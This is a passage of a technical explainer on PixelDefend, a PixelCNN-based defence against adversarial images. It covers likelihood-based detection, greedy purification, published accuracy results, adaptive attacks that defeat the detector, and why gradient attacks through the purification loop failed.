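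The correction works when the foreign images are much simpler than CIFAR-10. It barely helps on CIFAR-100 and makes detection worse on TinyImageNet. Photographs in both datasets resemble CIFAR-10 in style and differ mainly in what they show. These results are more relevant to PixelDefend because adversarial images are also photographs with nearly normal statistics. None of the tests of these three repairs used adversarial images.

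### Can likelihood be the right score at all?

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object to the principle of using likelihood to find anomalies because a density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. Recording brightness on a logarithmic scale instead of a linear one stretches some regions and compresses others, which can change which of two pictures has the higher density, even though the pictures and their population stay the same. The method therefore implicitly assumes that the chosen coordinates are the right ones. The argument applies directly to flows such as Glow. Relabeling the discrete values does not change the probabilities a PixelCNN gives them, but the choice of scale still affects how brightness is rounded to 256 levels.

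*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives an example in which a better density model makes a worse detector. It starts with a Gaussian model that fits the familiar data well and gradually replaces the model's covariance with a trivial one. Detection improves at every step, even though the fit gets worse.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) make a case for likelihood in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proving that it is the optimal score if foreign inputs are uniformly distributed. The best way to tell two known distributions apart is to compare the input's probability under each, and if one distribution gives every input the same probability, only the other affects the ranking. An image drawn uniformly from the 256³⁰⁷² possible images would almost certainly look like static, and random noise is the one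 case in the table that likelihood handles perfectly. House numbers are far from uniformly distributed, and so are adversarial images, which an attacker places within a few colour levels of real photographs.

The problem is still open in 2026. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) shows in theory that raising the entropy, or unpredictability, of foreign data improves detection, and reports that a method based on this restored the expected order of likelihoods on ten pairs of datasets. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, call likelihoods "notoriously unreliable" for this task. A flow turns an image into random-looking numbers, and they test those numbers because foreign images make them atypical in ways that the likelihood does not capture. Their test is designed for single images, unlike the typicality test. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced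 Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) observes that likelihood ratios, complexity corrections and typicality tests all reduce the model's information to one or a few numbers.

### An attacker who knows the detector

Images of house numbers happen to pass a likelihood test, but an attacker can also design images to pass it. The PixelCNN makes this easy because it scores an existing image in a single differentiable pass through the network. The attacker can therefore compute how each colour value affects the likelihood, just as for the classifier's loss, and use both gradients together to alter the image.

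Uesato and colleagues carried out this attack on CIFAR-10 with a PixelCNN that averaged 3.02 bits per dimension on clean test images. They first confirmed that detection works against an attacker who ignores it. A cut-off at 4.68 bits per dimension flagged 1% of clean images and 99.7% of adversarial images from a standard PGD attack with a budget of 8. They then changed what the attack minimises to

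J(x) + λ · l_CNN(x),

where J is their usual loss, the classifier's margin for the true label, l_CNN is the negative log-likelihood and λ sets the balance between the two. The budget and the PGD procedure stayed the same. At the same cut-off, the detector now caught 0% of the adversarial images.

The new images even received higher likelihoods than the photographs they came from. The complexity bias may explain this. With changes of up to 8 colour levels, an attacker can smooth away some of a photograph's natural grain, which can raise the likelihood more than the adversarial pattern lowers it.

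There seems to be no published attack on the p-value, but the same result applies to it. An adversarial image more probable than its original has a p-value at least as high, so any cut-off that accepts the original also accepts the adversarial image. A two-sided test would be harder to fool, though the attacker could presumably adjust λ until the score fell in the middle of the clean range. The likelihood ratio is the difference between two PixelCNN scores, so it also has usable gradients. Most compressors have no usable gradients, so an attack on the complexity correction would need a differentiable substitute or a gradient-free search.

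Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed ten other detectors, so PixelDefend's was not unusually weak in this respect. Florian Tramèr later gave a general reason to expect such failures in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022). Suppose a detector and a classifier together accept and correctly label a clean photograph, and either reject or correctly label every image within 8 levels of it. One can then build a classifier that needs no detector and correctly labels every image within 4 levels of the photograph. Given an input, the new classifier searches all images within 4 levels of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns the original classifier's label for that image.

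If the input is an attacked photograph, the clean original lies within 4 levels of it, so the search always finds something. Any image it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the original, and by assumption the classifier labels it correctly. The search may have to go through 9³⁰⁷² images, which makes it too slow to be a practical classifier. Still, if robust detection is possible at one budget, robust classification is possible at half that budget, so a claim of robust detection deserves as much scepticism as the corresponding claim of robust classification. PixelDefend's purification step resembles a fast, approximate version of this search, since it also looks near the input for a more acceptable image and has the classifier label that one.

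## How purification works, step by step

A detector can reject an attacked image, but that leaves the image unlabelled. Song and colleagues wanted the classifier to still label such images correctly, so PixelDefend also alters the input before classification.

### The aim, and why exact search is out of reach

Given an input X, purification looks for the image X* that solves

max p(X*) subject to ‖X* − X‖∞ ≤ ε_defend.

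PixelDefend looks for the most probable image in which every colour value lies within ε_defend of the input's value. The true distribution p of photographs is unknown, so PixelDefend uses the PixelCNN's probability p_CNN instead. The PixelCNN and the classifier are trained on the same images.

The constraint is meant to preserve what the picture shows. Song and colleagues argue that changes this small are imperceptible and do not change the true label. However, the purifier's changes can add to the attacker's. With an attack budget of 8 and a defence budget of 16, a purified CIFAR-10 image can differ from the clean photograph by up to 24 levels, or 9% of the colour scale. On Fashion MNIST, budgets of 25 and 32 allow a difference of up to 57 levels, or 22%.

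If ε_defend is at least as large as ε_attack, the clean photograph satisfies the constraint. The exact solution is then at least as probable as the clean photograph, though it may be a different image.

At ε_defend = 16, each colour value can stay the same or move up or down by as many as 16 levels, which gives up to 33 settings. An image has 3,072 colour values, so the search covers up to 33³⁰⁷² images, a number with 4,665 digits. Even a search this large would be easy if the values were independent of one another, because one could choose the best setting for each value separately, with at most 3,072 × 33 = 101,376 comparisons.

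In a PixelCNN, each value appears in its own factor of the chain rule and as a condition in later factors, so choosing a value that is probable in itself can make everything after it less probable. Dynamic programming solves such optimization problems efficiently when each value depends on only one or two others, but a PixelCNN's predictions can depend on hundreds of earlier values. Song and colleagues call the exact problem computationally intractable and approximate the solution with greedy decoding.

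### Algorithm 1

The purification procedure, which Song and colleagues label Algorithm 1, is short:

```
X* ← X
for each row i, each column j, each channel k:
    x ← X[i, j, k]
    R ← all levels from max(x − ε_defend, 0) to min(x + ε_defend, 255)
    compute the PixelCNN's softmax for X*
    X*[i, j, k] ← the level in R with the highest probability at [i, j, k]
```

The first line copies the input into a working image X*. The loops then go through X* in the PixelCNN's raster order, taking red, green and blue in turn within each pixel. The algorithm visits each of the 3,072 values only once.

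For each value, the algorithm first computes the allowed range R. An input value of 120 gives a range from 104 to 136, with 33 candidates. The max and min keep the range within the colour scale, so an input value of 5 gives a range from 0 to 21, with 22 candidates, and an input value of 0 gives 17 candidates.

The PixelCNN then computes its softmax output. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is an array of 32 × 32 × 3 × 256 probabilities, one for each possible level of each colour value. The algorithm uses only the 256 probabilities for the current position. The network's masks make these depend only on earlier positions, where X* already holds purified values, so the attacker's changes that remain at later positions don't affect the current choice.

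The last line picks the most probable level in the range. If the input value is 120 and the PixelCNN gives 125 the highest probability, the value becomes 125. If the probabilities instead peak at 90 and fall steadily on either side, the value becomes 104, the allowed level closest to the peak.

The input value affects this choice only by fixing the range. Algorithm 1 gives 120 no preference over the other 32 candidates, whereas many denoising methods weigh the observed value against a prediction. It therefore alters clean photographs too. At 3.0 bits per dimension, the PixelCNN assigns the true values of a clean test image a geometric mean probability of 2⁻³, or one in eight, so another level in the range will often be more probable. Athalye and colleagues describe PixelDefend as projecting an image back onto the data manifold, the set of natural-looking images, but Algorithm 1 is not a projection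 in the strict sense because it can change an image that is already on the manifold.

A PixelCNN generates a new image in almost the same way, except that it draws each value at random from all 256 levels according to their probabilities. Song and colleagues also compare Algorithm 1 to the greedy decoding common in sequence-to-sequence models, such as translation systems that write one word at a time and always choose the most probable next word.

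The fixed order limits the context for each prediction. The red value in the top left corner has no earlier values to depend on, so the PixelCNN's prediction for it is the same for every image. Other values have more context, but only from above and from the left in the same row. If an aeroplane's wing continues below the current pixel, the prediction can't use that part of the wing. A poor choice near the top also becomes part of the context for everything after it. *Hilbert-based Generative Defense for Adversarial Examples* criticises PixelDefend's raster order, which jumps across the whole picture at the end of every row, and replaces it with a Hilbert curve, a winding path on which each pixel is next to the one before.

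### What greedy decoding can miss

Choosing the best value at every step does not always produce the best image. Take a two-pixel image where each pixel can be 0 or 1 and the defence budget allows every setting. The first pixel is 0 with probability 0.55 and 1 with probability 0.45. If it is 0, the second pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is 1, the second pixel is 0 with probability 0.9.

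| First pixel | Second pixel | Probability of the image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045 |

Greedy decoding sets the first pixel to 0, because 0 has probability 0.55 and 1 has probability 0.45, and ends with an image of probability 0.275. The most probable image starts with a 1 and has probability 0.405.

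If the input is already the most probable image, greedy decoding replaces it with a less probable one, and the probability falls from 0.405 to 0.275. Algorithm 1 guarantees only that each new value is at least as probable as the old one, given the purified values before it. The purified image as a whole can still be less probable than the input, because the input's probability is a product of factors that depend on the old values.

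These small losses would add up to 858 bits in an image made of 1,536 independent pairs like this one, with greedy decoding losing 0.56 bits per pair. That is 0.28 bits per dimension, slightly more than the improvement from the first PixelCNN (3.14) to PixelCNN++ (2.92).

Beam search, a common remedy in machine translation, keeps several of the most probable partial solutions at each step instead of one. Keeping two partial images would find the best image in this example, with about twice the computation. Beam search would still not be guaranteed to find the best image for a real photograph, where the benefit of choosing a particular value may appear only hundreds of values later.

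### Comparison with a gradient method

Song and colleagues first tried to solve the problem with L-BFGS-B, a standard gradient-based optimiser that keeps every variable between a lower and an upper bound. This suits the constraint, which limits each colour value to its own range.

Song and colleagues compared greedy decoding with L-BFGS-B on the first ten CIFAR-10 test images, which they attacked with FGSM at a budget of 8. They ran L-BFGS-B 100 times on each image from random starting points. Most runs failed to make the FGSM image more probable, and they often made it less probable. The researchers attribute this to the PixelCNN's rugged gradient landscape, in which the direction of improvement changes abruptly from one point to the next. Greedy decoding was much better at raising the probability, although the purified images remained less probable than clean ones.

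The random starting points may have put L-BFGS-B at a disadvantage. If Song and colleagues drew them uniformly from the allowed set, each was the FGSM image plus random noise of up to 16 levels. The starting points would then average at least log₂ 33, or about 5.04, bits per dimension, compared with 3.0 for clean images. This figure comes from the lower bound for random noise, with 33 possible shifts instead of 17, and ignores values near the ends of the colour scale. L-BFGS-B would have had to remove all this noise before it could improve on the FGSM image. A run that started from the FGSM image and accepted only improvements could not have ended with a less probable image.

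Uesato and colleagues later used gradients in an attack to raise the likelihood a PixelCNN assigns to images. The L-BFGS-B experiment is therefore weak evidence that gradients cannot do this at all. It is reasonable evidence that greedy decoding purifies better than L-BFGS-B with random starts, at least on the ten images and one attack tested.

The remaining gap between purified and clean images also shows that greedy decoding falls short of the optimum in practice. FGSM changed each value by at most 8 levels and the purifier could change it by up to 16, so every clean photograph was in the allowed set. A purified image that is less probable than its clean original is therefore not the most probable image in that set.

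### Likelihoods after purification

Song and colleagues also computed p-values for purified images from all five perturbations, using more images than the ten-image comparison did. Purification moved the p-values closer to the even spread expected of clean images and made the detector much less able to separate perturbed images from clean ones. They report that purified images were barely distinguishable from clean ones only for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, whose images were harder to detect even before purification.

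The PixelCNN that computed these p-values also guided the purification. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning (2019)*, a review, compares PixelDefend to MagNet, an earlier defence, and notes that PixelDefend uses a single model as both detector and "reformer". Greedy decoding selects values to which this model assigns high probability, so higher p-values confirm that the search works but are not independent evidence that the purified images resemble natural photographs. A density model that played no part in purification would provide a better test.

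A normal p-value also does not guarantee a correct label. The purifier does not use the classifier, so it can make an image more probable and still leave enough of the attack to cause an error. The only way to check is to measure the classifier's accuracy on purified images.

An operator who wants both detection and purification has to compute the p-value on the raw input, because purification removes much of the evidence of an attack.

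### Speed

Purification needs a new prediction after every change, so a direct implementation of Algorithm 1 takes 3,072 passes through the PixelCNN per CIFAR-10 image. Most of that computation is redundant, because changing one value leaves much of the network's internal state unchanged.

Ramachandran, Paine and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Generation for Convolutional Autoregressive Models*, store these internal states and reuse them. They report that this makes PixelCNN++ generate images up to 183 times faster. Song and colleagues adopted the method, and PixelDefend purified an average of 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second on one NVIDIA TITAN Xp graphics card. At that rate, purifying the 10,000 test images takes about 46 minutes.

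If the purifier works in batches, a single image may take much longer than the average time per image. The image generator that Song and colleagues published with their code can produce up to 200 images at once. If the purifier did the same, a full batch would take about 56 seconds at the reported rate, and no image would be ready much sooner. That would be acceptable for an experiment but not for a service that has to answer immediately.

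The benefit of caching varies greatly between set-ups. *Accelerating Feedforward Computation via Parallel Nonlinear Equation Solving (2020)* treats the values of an image as the unknowns in a system of equations and updates many of them in parallel. For CIFAR-10 sampling with PixelCNN++, its hybrid methods were 1.20 times as fast as cached generation and about 2.1 times as fast as generation without a cache, so caching alone gave a speed-up of only about 1.75 times. These figures are for generating images, but Algorithm 1 has the same sequential structure, so parallel updates should in principle also work for purification.

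Song and colleagues suggest avoiding the loop by training a purification network to move images directly to more probable regions. They propose denoising autoencoders, which are trained to restore corrupted inputs, as a possible starting point.

### Choosing the defence budget

Song and colleagues use a fixed defence budget for each dataset, 16 for CIFAR-10 and 32 for Fashion MNIST, to show that PixelDefend does not require knowledge of the attack budget. Choosing the defence budget still involves a guess about the attacker, because a clean photograph can lie outside the allowed set if the attack budget is larger. The largest attack budget they tested on CIFAR-10 was also 16, which leaves the clean photograph only just inside the set.

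Song and colleagues warn that too large a budget would turn every image into the mode, the most probable image. At ε_defend = 255, every value's range covers the whole colour scale, so the input has no influence and Algorithm 1 always returns the same image, a greedy approximation that may differ from the true mode. A classifier would then give every input the same label and be right on 10% of a test set with ten equally common classes.

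Even much smaller values of ε_defend can erase detail. Suppose a cat's whisker has a brightness of 150 and the fur behind it 130. At ε_defend = 16, the whisker can take any value from 134 to 166 and the fur any value from 114 to 146. These ranges overlap, so if the PixelCNN assigns smooth fur a higher probability, purification can set both to 140, which erases the whisker. Only contrasts of more than 32 levels are certain to survive in some form. At the Fashion MNIST setting of 32, this threshold rises to 64 levels, a quarter of the brightness scale.

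Song and colleagues report that purified images look much cleaner than attacked ones. The same loss of faint contrast may be part of the reason, since greedy decoding distinguishes an attacker's pattern from a faint whisker only by how probable each is.

### Adaptive PixelDefend

A clean image gains nothing from purification and may lose detail, so Song and colleagues also propose setting the defence budget according to the input's likelihood. Probable images would get a small budget and improbable ones a large budget. They tested a simple version with a threshold τ:

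ε(X) = 0 if BPD(X) < τ, and ε(X) = ε_defend otherwise.

Images that score below a threshold of 3.2 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10, or 1.8 for Fashion MNIST, go to the classifier unchanged. Algorithm 1 purifies the others with the usual perturbation budget.

Both the conference paper and the workshop version describe the rule differently, stating that the budget becomes zero if the image's *probability* is below the threshold. Taken literally, this would purify the probable images and leave the suspicious ones alone, the opposite of what Song and colleagues intended. The rule makes sense only if "probability" here means bits per dimension, the unit they use for the thresholds, where a low score means a probable image.

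Song and colleagues' explanation of how they chose the thresholds has a similar problem. They say they used validation data to find the lowest value that "did not decrease the performance of the strongest adversary", presumably meaning accuracy against the strongest attack. In bits per dimension, the lowest such value would be zero, at which the purifier processes every image and the variant is identical to ordinary PixelDefend. "Lowest" presumably refers to probability, so they would have chosen the highest value in bits per dimension that did not reduce this accuracy.

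Clean CIFAR-10 test images average 3.0 bits per dimension, below the threshold of 3.2, so an average one is not purified. Clean Fashion MNIST test images average 2.7, well above the threshold of 1.8, so an average one is still purified. Only images to which the PixelCNN assigns unusually high probability skip purification on that dataset.

The rule is also abrupt. A CIFAR-10 photograph that scores 3.19 stays unchanged, while one that scores 3.21 can change by up to 16 levels in every value. A gradual rule would be closer to the original idea but would have more settings to choose. The purification command that Song and colleagues published with their code takes a single defence budget for a whole dataset and lists no threshold option, so an operator would have to add the threshold check.

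Song and colleagues concede that the adaptive variant is not strictly attack-agnostic, because they chose the threshold using knowledge of the possible attacks. A new attack that lowers the likelihood less than the known ones could produce images below the threshold, which would reach the classifier unpurified.

An attacker could also optimise images to score below the threshold. The images that Uesato and colleagues optimised for likelihood scored lower than clean photographs, which averaged 3.02 bits per dimension. If the same attack worked as well on PixelDefend's model, most of its images would probably fall below 3.2. The attacker would then only have to fool the classifier and keep the score low, without predicting what Algorithm 1 does to an image.

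## Accuracy against attacks computed on the classifier alone

Song and colleagues measured accuracy by attacking a trained classifier, purifying the resulting images and then running the classifier on them again. The attack command in their published code has no option to include PixelDefend.

Song and colleagues call these attacks white-box because the attacker has the classifier's weights, but the label fits only the classifier. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which proposes another purification method, labels a 20-step PGD attack "gray-box" and uses "white-box" for attacks adapted to the purifier.

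### Results on CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST

The first table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The budget columns show accuracy under the "strongest attack", the one of the five perturbations that left the lowest accuracy for that row and budget. The defence budget is always 16.

| Classifier and defence | Clean images | Attack budget 2 | Attack budget 8 | Attack budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
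| ResNet | 92 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG | 89 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet trained on FGSM images | 91 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet trained on BIM images | 87 | 74 | 32 | 6 |
| ResNet with PixelDefend | 85 | 71 | 46 | 24 |
| VGG with PixelDefend | 82 | 80 | 61 | 48 |
| FGSM-trained ResNet with PixelDefend | 88 | 81 | 69 | 56 |
| FGSM-trained ResNet with adaptive PixelDefend | 90 | 81 | 70 | 56 |

The 69 should be 68, because that network labels only 68% of FGSM images correctly at a budget of 8. Song and colleagues also list a separate clean accuracy for each attack budget. For the ResNet with PixelDefend these are 85, 85 and 88, although neither the clean images nor the defence budget should change with the attack. The table uses the first value.

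At an attack budget of 8, purification raises the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet from 0% to 46%. PixelDefend works without retuning for each budget, but the ResNet's accuracy falls from 71% to 24% as the budget grows from 2 to 16. At a budget of 2, the BIM-trained ResNet does slightly better without a purifier, both under attack and on clean images.

On Fashion MNIST the defence budget is 32. Where the table gives two clean figures, they are for budgets of 8 and 25, presumably because Song and colleagues trained a separate network for each.

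| Classifier and defence | Clean images | Attack budget 8 | Attack budget 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 93 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG | 92 | 36 | 8 |
| ResNet trained on FGSM images | 93 | 51 | 0 |
| ResNet trained on BIM images | 92 / 91 | 76 | 63 |
| ResNet with PixelDefend | 88 | 83 | 74 |
| VGG with PixelDefend | 89 | 85 | 82 |
| FGSM-trained ResNet with PixelDefend | 90 / 89 | 85 | 76 |
| FGSM-trained ResNet with adaptive PixelDefend | 91 | 85 | 84 |

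Purification lowers the ordinary ResNet's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 92% to 85%, which nearly doubles the errors. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many inputs are attacked. If a share a of the inputs carries the strongest attack at a budget of 8, purifying everything loses 7(1 − a) percentage points on clean images and gains 46a on attacked ones. The loss and gain are equal at a = 7/53, or about 13%. For the FGSM-trained ResNet with the adaptive variant, which leaves probable images unpurified, accuracy on clean images falls by only one point, and the loss and gain are equal at about 1.4%. Both percentages hold only if all errors are equally bad and attackers ignore the purifier.

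### Where the headline figures come from

The two figures in the headline increase from 32% to 70% on CIFAR-10 come from different networks. The 32% is for a ResNet trained on BIM images, without a purifier, and the 70% is for a ResNet trained on FGSM images, with adaptive purification. Song and colleagues compared the best result without PixelDefend with the best result using it, which is a reasonable way to rank methods but does not isolate the effect of purification.

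For a fixed network, purification raises accuracy by more than the headline 38 points. It adds 46 points for the ordinary ResNet, 61 for the VGG and 68 for the FGSM-trained ResNet, all of which score 0% without it. The adaptive rule then adds one or two points. The tables don't include a BIM-trained network with PixelDefend, so they don't show whether purification would improve the strongest baseline.

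The attacks behind the two headline figures also test the baseline, a BIM-trained ResNet, much more severely than they test PixelDefend. The algorithms are the same, but the attacker computes gradients through the whole baseline and knows only the classifier half of PixelDefend.

The baseline may also be weaker than it could have been. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues drew each budget from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8, took the absolute value and capped it at 16. About 70% of the training budgets were therefore below 8. Training only at a budget of 8 might have raised accuracy at that budget above 32%, though the network would probably have been less protected against larger changes.

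On Fashion MNIST, the headline increase from 63% to 84% at a budget of 25 compares the same two methods. The 84% is hard to reconcile with the other results. The adaptive variant either purifies an image or passes it on unchanged. At this budget, the FGSM-trained ResNet correctly labels 0% of unpurified BIM images and 76% of purified ones. Passing some images on unchanged could not raise the accuracy above 76%, yet the adaptive variant's accuracy on BIM images is listed as 84%. The classifier, the attack images or the purification settings must have differed between the two rows. The VGG with ordinary PixelDefend reaches 82%, so the improvement over the 63% baseline does not depend on the 84% figure.

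### Why some attacks are easier to repair

Accuracy varies widely between attacks, which the average doesn't show. The next table gives results for the ordinary ResNet on CIFAR-10 at an attack budget of 8. It includes feature squeezing, a simpler defence that reduces the number of colours and then smooths the image with a small median filter.

| Perturbation | No defence | Feature squeezing | PixelDefend |
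|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 84 | 85 |
| Random noise | 87 | 82 | 83 |
| FGSM | 15 | 20 | 46 |
| BIM | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| DeepFool | 6 | 75 | 80 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 78 | 78 |

BIM and Carlini-Wagner both reduce the undefended ResNet to 0% accuracy, but PixelDefend repairs far more of the Carlini-Wagner images. This is probably because Carlini-Wagner, like DeepFool, searches for the smallest change that crosses the classifier's decision boundary, so its images end up just past it. BIM keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps, even after the classifier has made an error, and can push an image far beyond the boundary.

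A purifier can remove very little of a perturbation and still succeed against an attack that completely defeats the bare classifier. As an invented example, suppose the classifier's margin for the true label, which is negative when the classifier errs, is +5 on a clean photograph. A minimal attack lowers it by 5.1, to −0.1, and BIM lowers it by 25, to −20. If the margin changes in proportion to the perturbation, a purifier can restore the correct label by removing just over 2% of the minimal attack's perturbation, but it would have to remove more than 80% of BIM's.

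The feature squeezing results support this explanation. Feature squeezing does about as well as PixelDefend on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images without any model of what photographs look like, so almost any mild disturbance seems to be enough to counter these attacks. High accuracy on them is therefore weak evidence for PixelDefend's central idea. PixelDefend's 46% on BIM images is more informative, but the comparison with feature squeezing's 0% may be unfair. Song and colleagues' code can include squeezing in the attack itself, so feature squeezing may have faced a harder test.

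Accuracy after purification also changes with the budget as the explanation predicts. On Carlini-Wagner images it is 78% at budgets of 2, 8 and 16, because the attack looks for the smallest change that works and doesn't use the extra budget. On BIM images it falls from 71% to 46% to 25%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends checking that a larger budget makes an attack succeed more often, and treats failure of this check as a sign of a flawed evaluation. It also says that an iterative attack should beat a single-step one. BIM easily beats FGSM on the bare ResNet, but after purification the two tie at 46% at a budget of 8, and BIM is slightly weaker at 16, because its extra steps tune the image for the classifier and purification then changes the image.

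Song and colleagues suggest that purified images still contain some of the perturbation and that adversarially trained networks tolerate it better. This could explain why a ResNet trained on FGSM images scores 0% alone under the strongest attack but nearly 70% with the purifier.

Purification lowers this network's accuracy against FGSM, though. At a budget of 8, it labels 91% of FGSM images correctly without a purifier, but only 68% with PixelDefend and 67% with feature squeezing. The network may have learned to handle complete FGSM patterns but not partly erased ones. The 91% does not show general robustness, because the same network labels only 7% of BIM images correctly. Carlini and colleagues warn in their guidelines that weak adversarial training can stop FGSM by changing the gradient around an image so that it points in a useless direction.

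### The worst attack on average and the worst attack for each image

The "strongest attack" figures are for an attacker who uses the same attack on every image. An attacker with a copy of the system can instead try several attacks on each image and keep whichever works. The following example has three images and two attacks.

| Image | After attack A | After attack B | After the better attack for that image |
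|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| 2 | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Accuracy | 67% | 67% | 33% |

The method used in the PixelDefend tables would give 67%, the lower of the two averages. But an attacker who picks the better attack for each image can cause errors on two of the three, so the accuracy that matters is 33%. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls this combined approach attack bundling and shows that the gap between the two measures can be close to 100 percentage points. If each of n attacks fools a different one of n images, each attack alone has an error rate of 1/n, but the bundled attack has an error rate of 100%.

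The published averages are not enough to determine the gap for PixelDefend. On the ordinary ResNet at a budget of 8, FGSM and BIM each still cause errors on 54% of the images after purification. If they fool the same images, accuracy against both together is 46%. If their successes are independent, it is 0.46 × 0.46, or about 21%. An accuracy of 0% is also consistent with the averages. The overlap is probably large, since both attacks follow gradients of the same classifier and some images are hard to classify anyway. Carlini and colleagues note that accuracy against the strongest single attack is often close to the per-image result in practice. They still recommend reporting the per-image result, which needs only the stored predictions for each image.

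Bundling would select the most effective of the existing perturbed images for each photograph, but would not search for a new one that survives purification. The tests would still not be end-to-end, because all five perturbations are generated without using the purifier.

### What an attacker unaware of the purifier can establish

These experiments show that PixelDefend repairs many images from attackers who do not take it into account. Uesato and colleagues confirmed this by making FGSM images with the undefended network and purifying them with a defence budget of 16. They measured 75% accuracy at an attack budget of 8. The original results gave 46% for an ordinary ResNet, which suggests that accuracy depends heavily on the classifier or other details of the set-up.

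Such protection can be useful when an operator adds PixelDefend to a model already in service, because adversarial images prepared earlier for that model will often stop working. The benefit lasts only until attackers learn about the purifier or test their images against the service. Carlini and colleagues argue that defenders should assume attackers know how the defence works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a system's security may depend on keeping its keys secret, but not its design. They call resistance to an attacker unaware of the defence an "absolute bare-minimum" that gives no reason to expect success against other attacks.

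Images computed on the undefended classifier are still useful in a full evaluation as a transfer attack, which tries images made for one model on another. Carlini and colleagues recommend using the undefended classifier to make these images, but advise making ones that it misclassifies with high confidence, since these are more likely to fool the defended system. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images that barely cross the decision boundary are poorly suited to transfer attacks.

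At a budget of 8, 54% of the BIM images, which are computed without the purifier, still fool the ordinary ResNet after purification. A fully informed attacker could use all of these images too, so the remaining 46% is only an upper bound on the robust accuracy of the whole system. End-to-end attacks later reduced the accuracy to 9%.

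## Why gradients through the purification loop failed

The accuracy figures in the PixelDefend papers come from attacks on the classifier alone, but Song and colleagues also tried an end-to-end attack. They unrolled the purification loop, writing out each pass as its own set of network layers, then added the classifier at the end and ran BIM on the combined network. The attack returned images identical to the originals. Song and colleagues attribute this to vanishing gradients, which shrink towards zero as they pass back through a very deep network.

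The attack took about 10 hours for 100 images on one TITAN Xp graphics card, and the resulting images failed to fool PixelDefend. But because the attack returned its inputs unchanged, the experiment tested PixelDefend only on clean photographs and did not show how it handles images that an end-to-end attack has altered.

Unrolling alone does not make Algorithm 1 differentiable, because each pass picks the most probable level in a range, and this choice has no useful derivative. Song and colleagues must have replaced it with something smoother, but neither the conference paper nor the workshop version describes the replacement. The instructions in their code release do not cover an unrolled purifier, and their conference poster does not mention the attempt. The papers also omit the attack budget, so the published description is not enough to repeat the experiment.

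### The discrete choice and the deep network

A gradient attack on PixelDefend faces two separate obstacles. The first is that Algorithm 1 makes a discrete choice, picking each output value from the whole colour levels within 16 of the input value. Suppose the input could take values between whole levels. Moving one value from 120.3 to 120.4 leaves the same levels in range, so the algorithm picks the same one. The output jumps when the range gains or loses a level and is otherwise constant, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. This would be true even of a single-pixel image, so it does not depend on depth.

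The other obstacle is the depth of the unrolled substitute. Its gradient exists, but part of it has to pass through thousands of network evaluations, each of which depends on the results of earlier ones. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, multiplies the derivatives along such a chain. If every one of the 3,072 steps multiplied the gradient by 0.99, the result would be

0.99³⁰⁷² ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

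With a factor of 1.01, the product would instead grow to about 2 × 10¹³. These numbers only illustrate how sensitive a long product is to the size of its factors. A real gradient is a sum over many paths. Most of them are much shorter than 3,072 steps, because a PixelCNN's prediction can depend directly on a value many positions earlier. The shortest path skips the later predictions, since each purified value also goes directly to the classifier.

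### The derivative of one purified value

The following derivation is reasoning from Algorithm 1, not a published result. Take one colour value x, treat colour levels as continuous, and hold the earlier purified values fixed. Assume that the PixelCNN's distribution for this value has a single peak at m and falls off on both sides. The most probable allowed value is then the peak itself, or the end of the range nearest to it:

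x* = min(max(m, x − ε_defend), x + ε_defend).

This operation is called clipping. Ignoring the ends of the colour scale, there are three cases.

| Position of the input | Purified value x* | Derivative of x* with respect to x |
|---|---|---|
| x more than ε_defend below the peak | x + ε_defend | 1 |
| x within ε_defend of the peak | m | 0 |
| x more than ε_defend above the peak | x − ε_defend | 1 |

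Suppose the peak is at 90 and the defence budget is 16. If the clean value is 95, an attacker with a budget of 8 can move it anywhere from 87 to 103, but purification always returns 90, which removes the attacker's change. If the clean value is 120, the attacker can move it anywhere from 112 to 128, and purification returns a value from 96 to 112. Purification lowers every value in this range by the same 16 levels, so the attacker's change remains in full.

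The same reasoning extends to a whole image. Let cⱼ be 1 where clipping moves the result away from the peak and 0 where it does not. A small change dx in the input then changes the purified values by

dx*ⱼ = cⱼ dxⱼ + (1 − cⱼ) Σ_{i<j} (∂mⱼ/∂x*ᵢ) dx*ᵢ.

A clipped value changes by the same amount as its own input and does not respond to changes in earlier purified values, while an unclipped value responds only to changes in those earlier values. Long products of derivatives can therefore build up only through unclipped values, and each clipped value lets the attacker change the classifier's input directly.

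Clipping must also happen fairly often. If no value were clipped, each would sit at the peak predicted from the purified values before it, and the whole image would be the same for every input. The ResNet labels 85% of purified clean photographs correctly, which would be impossible if they were all identical. In this single-peaked model, information about the photograph therefore enters the purified image at the clipped values, where the derivative is 1 however long the loop is.

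Real conditional distributions can have several peaks. As the input changes, the allowed range may come to include a second, higher peak, and the output then jumps to it. Such jumps can carry some information about the photograph into the output, which a derivative does not capture.

### Small gradients and zero gradients

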